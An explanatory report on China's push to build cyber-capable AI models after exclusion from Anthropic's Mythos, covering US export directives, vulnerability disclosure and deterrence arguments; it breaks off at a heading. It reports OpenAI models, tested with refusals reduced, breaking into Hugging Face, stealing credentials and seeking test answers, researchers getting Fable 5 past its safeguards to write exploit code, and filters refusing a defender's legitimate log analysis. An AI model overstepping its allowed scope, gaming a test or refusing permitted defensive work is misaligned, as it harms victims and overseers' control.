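# China's efforts to match American cyber-capable AI models, and how far they make it independent

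## What cyber-capable AI models do, and how China was shut out of the American ones

A cyber-capable AI model is a general AI model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and shared only with organisations it chose. A Chinese request for access failed. Chinese companies have since presented their own systems, and the Chinese and American governments are both drafting rules on who may have such models. Whether China can match the American models, and whether that would make it independent, depends on what these models do and what the American side has withheld.

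### Flaws, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a free software library that nearly every large video service relies on. FFmpeg decodes each frame of a video in numbered pieces called slices, and it keeps a table of which slice owns which block of the picture. In that table, 65,535 means that no slice owns the block yet. Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so for 16 years nobody noticed that the slice counter has no upper limit. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes data outside its reserved memory, and crashes.

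Software makers fix a vulnerability by releasing a patch, which is corrected code that users must install. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A vulnerability remains dangerous after its patch is published, because many users install the patch late or never, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Specialists call a vulnerability that already has a patch an N-day, and Carlini and colleagues attribute much of the real harm from hacking to N-days.

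An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. The researchers doubted, for instance, that anyone could use the FFmpeg flaw to do much more than cause a crash. A bug report usually comes with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that such a demonstration does not establish that an attacker could do any harm. The most severe result of a full exploit is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

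### From source code to a working attack

A language model by itself only produces text. To look for flaws, it needs an agent system, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a division of labour. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one. They put the target program and its source code (the text that programmers write) in a sealed environment without internet access, ran Mythos Preview there in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability.

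The model first rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet or checks users' identities may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, suggests where it might go wrong, and runs the program to test this, adding diagnostic tools where they help. It repeats these steps until it either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with a proof of concept. Another copy then checks whether the reported flaw is real and interesting, to weed out technically valid bugs that would affect almost nobody.

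This method works well for memory errors because an existing tool detects whenever a program accesses memory it shouldn't, so false findings are unlikely. The tool doesn't detect logic errors, such as a login page that lets visitors in without a password, so the researchers could not confirm those with the same certainty.

The next stage is to turn the flaw into an attack. A single flaw usually lets an attacker do only one small forbidden thing, such as read or overwrite a piece of protected memory, and modern operating systems have defences that make this nearly useless on its own. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, places its core at an unpredictable location in memory, so an attacker who can only write does not know what he is overwriting. A second flaw that lets him read memory can reveal the location. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview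 combined two, three or four flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of a Linux machine.

Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. It succeeded with FreeBSD, another operating system. Several hours after the request, and with no further human help, it delivered a complete exploit for a 17-year-old flaw that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for attacks of this kind in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The model can also work without source code, by reconstructing a plausible version from the finished program and searching that for flaws.

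### Open-weight and closed models

Who can do this depends on how a developer releases its model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its main models this way. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls or has approved, and users reach it only through a service, where the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

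The difference between closed and open models affects who can use them for hacking. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests or block a whole country. Once an open model's weights are released, nobody can recall them, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest that the company could discuss had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less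 than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen further findings.

Outsiders could check only a small part of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. For some of them it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the document, so that it can later prove it had the finding in April. It also hired professional security testers to review a sample of 198 reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. This supports the claim of thousands of serious flaws but doesn't prove it. The UK government's AI Security Institute independently evaluated the model and judged it a step up from its predecessors, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

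Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues describe the skill as a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently. A company in any country that builds a good enough programming model may therefore end up with a cyber-capable one.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems and in widely used free software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Participants used the model through Anthropic's service or the cloud platforms of Amazon,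 Google and Microsoft, but its weights remained closed to them.

The purpose was to give defenders a head start, meaning time with the model before attackers get a comparable one. Anthropic did not expect it to last long, estimating in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Since 6 October, qualified security professionals have also been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, and the Glasswing members are moving into that scheme.

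### Why China had no access

None of the launch partners is Chinese. Anthropic did not name the other organisations in its announcements, but they are almost certainly not Chinese either, because its rules exclude Chinese companies. Its terms of service had barred use from China well before Mythos existed, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries until Anthropic closed that gap in September 2025. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban has covered any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that Chinese developers could use Claude's answers to train rival models,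 a technique known as distillation. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China.

At a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to change their position and give Beijing access to Mythos. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that the company refused. The request did not officially come from the Chinese government, but it alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council. In China, the exclusion strengthened an argument that the country could not leave such a capability in foreign hands.

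### The June 2026 directive

Up to this point, a company had kept China out. In June the US government issued an order that for a time applied far beyond China.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

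The order applied worldwide, including inside the United States, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not limit the licence requirement to those countries.

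Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and it took effect immediately. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company's later tests found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

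Under three official opinions issued to industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014, letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export so long as no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's order was based on the opposite view. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court over the order. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence and legal authority. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in public use without restriction.

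Access returned in steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 companies and institutions regained the model this way, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that on the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners.

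On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with an added filter against the technique from Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gives these dates, reports that Mythos 5 was back only for a set of American organisations, while talks continued about the other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

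The end of the controls changed nothing for companies in China, because Anthropic's own terms still excluded them. But the 18 days of controls showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off a closed American model overnight.

### Systems and decisions that recur

| Date | System or decision | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's cyber-capable model, for selected organisations only |
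| 12 June 2026 | US directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Licence requirement for access by any foreign national |
| 26 June 2026 | Partial exemption | Return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations |
| 30 June 2026 | End of the directive | Removal of the controls on both models |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai |
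| 2026 | 360's tools | Flaw-finding systems from the Chinese security company 360 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | Model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI |
| 2026 | China's draft export list | Proposed Chinese controls on technology leaving the country |

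## The argument that China cannot depend on foreign models

Many Chinese analysts and executives concluded from their exclusion that the country needs a cyber-capable model of its own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Cyber-capable models greatly speed up the discovery of flaws.
2. American companies and the US government keep China away from the best of these models and will go on doing so.
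3. The exclusion exposes China, because both countries run much of the same software and whoever has the model learns of its flaws first.
4. A Chinese model would remove the exposure.

There is good evidence that AI models speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities and that China faces lasting exclusion from the American ones. But China's exposure is narrower than advocates of the argument suggest, and a Chinese model would remove only part of it.

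### Who makes the argument

Soon after Anthropic's announcement in April, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned that Project Glasswing would widen the gap between the American and Chinese AI industries. ChinaTalk quotes them in *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions. They wrote that Chinese finance, energy, government and health systems run on open-source software and common operating systems in which Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws. Glasswing members could fix these flaws quickly, they said, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own, which would cost more and leave them exposed for longer. IDC sells market research to technology companies, some of which stand to gain from higher security spending.

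The best-known advocate, Zhou Hongyi, has more at stake. He founded 360, a security company that sells to businesses and government, and he is a member of China's top political advisory body. At a conference in Beijing on 24 June, he said that a weapon that could change the balance between attack and defence could not remain solely in others' hands. The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that he presented two of 360's products at the same event and called one of them China's version of Mythos. Zhou also compares such models to nuclear weapons, which is an argument about deterrence rather than dependence.

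Chinese officials have been less public. According to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, relaying an August Bloomberg report, they feared that someone could use Mythos or a similar American model as a weapon against China, and they questioned why Anthropic denied the country access for normal purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out the irony of a government that promotes open AI abroad being so worried about a closed model it cannot get. The officials were preparing for AI talks with the United States before a summit on 24 September, so the complaint may also have been a bargaining position. On 30 August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused Washington of trying to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes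 Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

The newest version of the argument dates from December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Global Times, a state-owned Chinese newspaper, published an article on self-reliance that focused on remarks by Chen Libo, a senior engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He was speaking at an open day held by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. Chen has hunted software flaws for years, and his university profile lists his selection as a high-level scientific talent for the armed forces.

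### Sympathy, suspicion and "protection money"

Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of the political views of Anthropic's chief executive. But ChinaTalk found that programmers there like it anyway, and that few commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

GeekPark, a technology outlet for entrepreneurs, published a pseudonymous article defending Anthropic's restraint. The writer argued that a company has to disclose such a threat so that defenders act, but that releasing the capability could cause a catastrophe. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged this correctly. A security researcher under the pseudonym Wen'an also thought Glasswing made sense. Serious attacks used to take skilled people months, and Wen'an expected AI to let people with almost no skill carry them out. Wen'an therefore thought large companies needed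 time to search their own systems first.

GeekPark's Founder Park was much more suspicious. It imagined Anthropic announcing that AI can now find flaws on a large scale and that evil nations will be able to do the same within a year, then selling protection to companies whose values it approves of. Selling access to a model makes money, it wrote, but so does "collecting protection money". A company doing this would have little reason to sell its best model openly. Rival developers could then no longer train on that model's answers, and Founder Park called it an illusion to believe that Chinese companies would soon catch up.

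Events so far have not supported this. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, though not in China. The blogger Cyber Zen Heart, a more moderate commentator, had thought the April announcement was partly about safety and partly about price. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, well above the price of Anthropic's previous best model.

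Some Chinese scholars see the danger as a reason for cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in September that both governments were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks. But Sun also described a Chinese concern that the United States might use "security" to hold back China's technology.

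### How much faster discovery has become

Zhou has claimed that Mythos made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Better evidence supports a smaller effect. Anthropic reported in a May update on Glasswing that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

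Evidence from outside Glasswing supports the same conclusion. Calif, a small American security company, used AI to find a flaw in the Chinese app WeChat and write a first working attack in about two days. Building a worm, a program that spreads by itself from victim to victim, took another week. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. Chen called flaw-hunting "a fairly ordinary skill" for anyone with a frontier model.

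The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in Anthropic's figures, which outsiders could not check because the company withheld the details. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the published findings after five months and found many discrepancies, though it did not doubt that AI helps find flaws faster.

Even if the premise is true, China need not depend on one American model, because other tools find many of the same flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that researchers could already find many of the bugs without Mythos, often at lower cost. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws from Amazon's report. So a Chinese company without Mythos still has capable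 tools for finding flaws. These examples are weaker evidence that it could turn the flaws into working attacks, which is harder.

### An exclusion older than Mythos

Western software makers were already keeping Chinese organisations from learning about flaws early. In 2023 openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux supported by Huawei, applied to join a private mailing list on which Linux distributors learn of flaws before the public does. In the discussion of the application, Marcus (2023) feared that US companies on the list could not legally work with Chinese organisations. Another participant raised a 2021 Chinese rule that gives people who learn of a flaw two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, did not think the US sanctions against Huawei applied, but called the concern about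 the reporting rule valid and suggested that openEuler not join for now.

Microsoft restricted its early-warning programme for a similar reason in July 2025. The programme had given security companies, including at least a dozen from China, details of flaws at least 24 hours before the patches came out. Hackers then used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored groups and investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the details. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government now get only a general description, and only when the patch is released. They no longer receive code that demonstrates the flaw.

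The reporting rule played a part in both cases, and Anthropic imposed its ban partly because of a similar worry about Chinese law. Beijing could therefore reduce some of the exclusion by changing its law. It has shown no sign of doing so, and Washington would probably still object to Chinese access. According to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, the think tank's request for Mythos in Singapore alarmed US officials, who believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

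The June directive exposed other countries to the same problem. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the directive shut out even the cyber defenders of America's international partners.

The Bloomberg article in Deccan Chronicle notes that Anthropic's block does not seem to have stopped Chinese companies from using its products, and that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of accessing Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba has not responded. But such access is a poor basis for defending a bank or a power grid. Global Times reports that questions about security can trigger identity checks or account suspension, and Mythos Preview was never available through an ordinary account.

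### One-way transparency

Zhou calls the resulting danger "one-way transparency", meaning that the United States can scan Chinese systems for flaws while China cannot do the same. The Decoder quotes him as describing a situation in which the enemy is fast and China is slow. "One-way transparency" covers two worries, that Americans may find flaws in software only China uses and that they may be the first to learn of flaws in software everyone uses.

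The flaw Calif found in WeChat is a good test of the worry about Chinese software. An attacker on the victim's friends list only had to call, and the attack worked even if the victim didn't answer. WeChat and its Chinese version together had 1.439 billion monthly users at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, and many of them also make payments in the app.

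According to the timeline in Calif (2026), the company's AI discovered the flaw in July. Its engineers noticed the finding on 23 July and reported it to WeChat's owner, Tencent, the next day. Their WeChat accounts were then blocked for several days. They had a first attack for Android phones on 30 July and a finished worm on 11 August. Tencent released corrected versions of the app on 21 August, and a week later Calif confirmed that Tencent had protected all users with a fix on its side.

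A small American company found a way into China's most important app, and for at least ten days it had a working worm that most users had no defence against. This supports Zhou's argument. But Tencent learned of the flaw just one day after Calif's engineers did, and most of the delay was the time it took to repair it. Someone else who found such a flaw might not tell Tencent. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out much of America's electronic spying, was already testing Mythos in the spring. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that President Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping, acknowledged American cyberattacks on China by saying "what they do, we do too".

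Trump's remark also shows that "one-way" is an exaggeration. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. If Microsoft identified the SharePoint attackers correctly, Chinese hackers also exploited American software on a large scale without Mythos.

### One flaw in a shared library

The worry about shared software is easier to judge by following a single flaw. The FFmpeg flaw described earlier, with its unlimited slice counter, is a suitable example because Chinese and American video services both use this free library. The account below describes the usual path of such a flaw, since who can act at each point matters more than the exact dates for FFmpeg.

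At first, only whoever finds a flaw in FFmpeg knows about it. A Glasswing member could find the same flaw by running the same model on its own copy and, because the source code is open, fix that copy immediately. A Chinese video company would need another tool good enough to find the flaw. Exclusion delays Chinese companies most at this stage, and the disadvantage lasts until a public patch appears.

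The finder then has to check the flaw and report it privately to the library's maintainers, the programmers who look after it. Anthropic does this with the help of outside security companies, and it takes a while. Only 1,596 of 23,019 possible flaws had reached maintainers by late May, according to another review by VulnCheck. The maintainers write a fix while the flaw is still secret. Anthropic's policy allows 90 days before publication, with possible 14-day extensions and some wider exceptions.

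Exclusion can again put defenders behind shortly before a vulnerability is made public. Linux distributors on the private mailing list can prepare corrected versions in advance, so their users get them immediately on publication. A distributor outside the list, as openEuler was when it applied to join, can start only once the vulnerability is public. Members of Microsoft's old programme had a lead of at least 24 hours, which suggests how large the advantage is for commercial software.

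Once the patch is public, Chinese users can install it as soon as American users can. Anthropic normally waits another 45 days before it publishes details of the vulnerability, which gives users in both countries more time to update, though attackers can already study the patch. Companies that have built FFmpeg into their own products must update each product, and their customers must then install the new version. Many in both countries will be slow to do so, and access to Mythos does little to change that.

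Public patches protect Chinese users too, but many flaws have no patch. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. An organisation with a strong model can look for the remaining flaws in its own systems, while one without such a model has to wait for patches.

IDC's analysts overstated one part of this argument by assuming that Glasswing members would quickly receive information about flaws in shared software. Anthropic's procedure is to report open-source flaws to the maintainers, wherever they live, and members gain mainly from being able to search for flaws themselves. The American government also has a reason to disclose flaws in shared software, since American companies run the same code and remain exposed until someone repairs it.

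### The cryptography weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, patching a single program cannot remove them. Users have to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses.

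The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The NSA had sounded more worried earlier that week, calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

This case supports the Chinese argument better than anything known about Mythos. The two companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. The US government therefore knew for some time about weaknesses in systems used worldwide, while other governments presumably did not. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both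 companies to suspend the research.

Global Times concluded that if only a handful of foreign models can find and repair flaws, outsiders in effect control the timing of China's defence. A participant in the same discussion as Chen called this a new technological chokepoint, a term Chinese commentators also use for the American chip controls. Chen was calmer, seeing cracks in the wall but not expecting anyone to break through it soon.

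China can adopt the remedy without American permission, because the post-quantum standards are public. But the change takes a long time, so anyone who heard of the weaknesses months before the rest had a useful lead. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Companies in Europe or Japan were at the same disadvantage as China, because they could not have used the unreleased models to find the weaknesses.

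### When an American company needed a Chinese model

Foreign companies can also depend on Chinese models. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets, discovered in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

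Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the material to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Claude Opus and Fable declined the requests, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. This analysis took hours instead of days and did not send any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

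On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had together carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would have left an American company unable to defend its own network. Sherman does not deny that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but he objects to judging a model's value for security by its country of origin. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

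GLM-5.2 was not the strongest model available, but Hugging Face needed one that was good enough and would answer. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, judged its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months before the breach. Hugging Face depended on Z.ai only to a limited extent, because the Chinese company could not take back a model running on Hugging Face's own computers. The provider of a closed American model, however, can cut off a Chinese customer. The openness of GLM-5.2 also has a drawback, since CAISI found that its safeguards also allow help with developing exploits.

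The breach also shows how much attackers still rely on ordinary carelessness. The models exploited common configuration mistakes to reach their target database. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the intruder, once inside, relied mostly on exposed credentials, and recommends familiar remedies such as passwords that expire quickly and accounts with as few rights as possible. One breach cannot prove that such failings cause most intrusions, and the SharePoint attacks show that attackers can also exploit unknown flaws in popular software. Still, Chinese companies could take these precautions today, without Mythos or a Chinese version of it.

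### What a Chinese model would change

A strong Chinese model would help most with software that Chinese companies write and can repair themselves. With one, Tencent might have found the WeChat flaw before Calif did. A Chinese company could also search open-source software for flaws and fix its own copy without waiting for news from abroad. It could search American commercial products too, but only the maker can properly repair those. A Chinese bank that found a flaw in Windows would still have to wait for Microsoft to fix it or stop using the affected part.

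Finding flaws is also no longer the slowest step. According to longform.social, some maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. A second country's models will add to the backlog. Z.ai claims its GLM models have already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the core of Linux, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

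Advocates of this argument admit that Chinese models are not yet good enough to remove the exposure. Chen said that they do well on clearly defined security tests but lag on harder work, such as finding bugs in mature, widely used software. Shared libraries and operating systems are software of this kind. Zhou estimated in June that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. He still argued that China had to start looking for software flaws with the models it had, because it could not wait for better ones.

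Even a model as good as Mythos would protect only those allowed to use it. 360 offers its flaw-finding tool only to an elite group of domestic partners. Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *第一时间解读* ("First Take"), an analysis for the consulting firm Gartner, warn that technology chiefs of other companies in China therefore face a "double exclusion", from the American model and from the Chinese one. Z.ai also limited its next model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners at first, but it planned to release the weights two weeks later and offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers. Releasing the weights would spare Chinese companies the double exclusion, but it would also give attackers the model.

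For companies that cannot wait for either, the Gartner analysts recommend checking continuously for weak points, repairing them faster and planning how to isolate local systems. Chen similarly wants organisations to use AI to attack their own systems every day and to rank the flaws by how exposed each one is, because there are "too many to fix one by one".

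## The argument that a Chinese model would deter attack

Zhou Hongyi also argued that a country with its own equivalent of Mythos is less likely to be attacked. In his Beijing speech of 24 June 2026, he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". In his view, mutual deterrence between nuclear powers is what has prevented nuclear war, and cybersecurity works the same way. The Decoder quotes his conclusion that China needs an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability". The News International's *New AI weapon?* reports that he expects the ability to find vulnerabilities to take over the role of nuclear weapons.

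Others in the Chinese security industry also speak of deterrence. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said China was the country best placed to launch AI-powered attacks on Britain. Xiao Xinguang of the security company Antiy replied that Britain wanted to keep its own ability to attack while stopping others from developing "deterrent countermeasures", according to *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026).

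To deter someone is to convince them that the drawbacks of an action outweigh its benefits. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the American political scientist Joseph Nye distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Zhou's comparison with nuclear weapons relies on deterrence by punishment. It holds only if a cyber-capable model can do decisive damage, the rival can see that China has one, China can still strike back after an attack, and the rival believes that it would. Nuclear weapons largely meet these conditions, but cyber-capable models meet them only in part and are least likely to deter espionage, the most common kind of serious hacking.

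### How much damage a model could do

A nuclear bomb destroys a city, and there is little defence against it. Cyberattacks have done far less damage. Nye's examples from before 2017 include Stuxnet, a program that destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and an attack that cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours. Attackers also cannot be sure what an attack will do, because the target may have patched the flaw or its network may differ from their map of it. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, a later review by Pijpers and Arnold, still found no catastrophic cyberattack, despite millions of intrusions a day.

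AI may change this. In December the British agency NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). But a model that finds more ways into a power company's network does not by itself make the effects of an attack predictable, and the company can use a similar model to find and close the same openings. Serious damage is plausible, but damage on a nuclear scale remains speculative.

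### Showing the weapon without losing it

An exploit loses much of its value once a rival has seen it, because the rival can patch the flaw, whereas a country can test a nuclear bomb openly without making the next one less effective. The political scientist Ben Buchanan explains in Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017) that states know little about each other's cyber capabilities because these come from intelligence agencies and need secrecy to work. Nye notes that a victim can punish even an unknown attacker by publishing the attacker's code, so that software makers can make it useless.

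States have looked for ways around this problem. According to a Washington Post report described by Defense One, the Obama administration responded to Russian interference in the 2016 election with an operation to plant code in sensitive Russian systems. The operation was "designed to be detected by Moscow" without doing significant damage. Nye asks whether Russia and China also meant the United States to find the malicious code they reportedly placed in its power grid.

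A model is easier to demonstrate than an exploit because its developer can publish test results and software flaws that are already fixed, and keep the rest secret. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April. 360 has announced that its tool found 3,432 vulnerabilities, but The Decoder points out that no independent tests support 360's claims.

Beijing might also prefer to hide its best model. In one of three scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and the rest of the world hears only rumours. Such a model could still help with spying or war, but it would be a poor deterrent. Nye thinks more openness about offensive capabilities could strengthen deterrence, as he believes it did with chemical weapons in the Second World War.

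### Striking back

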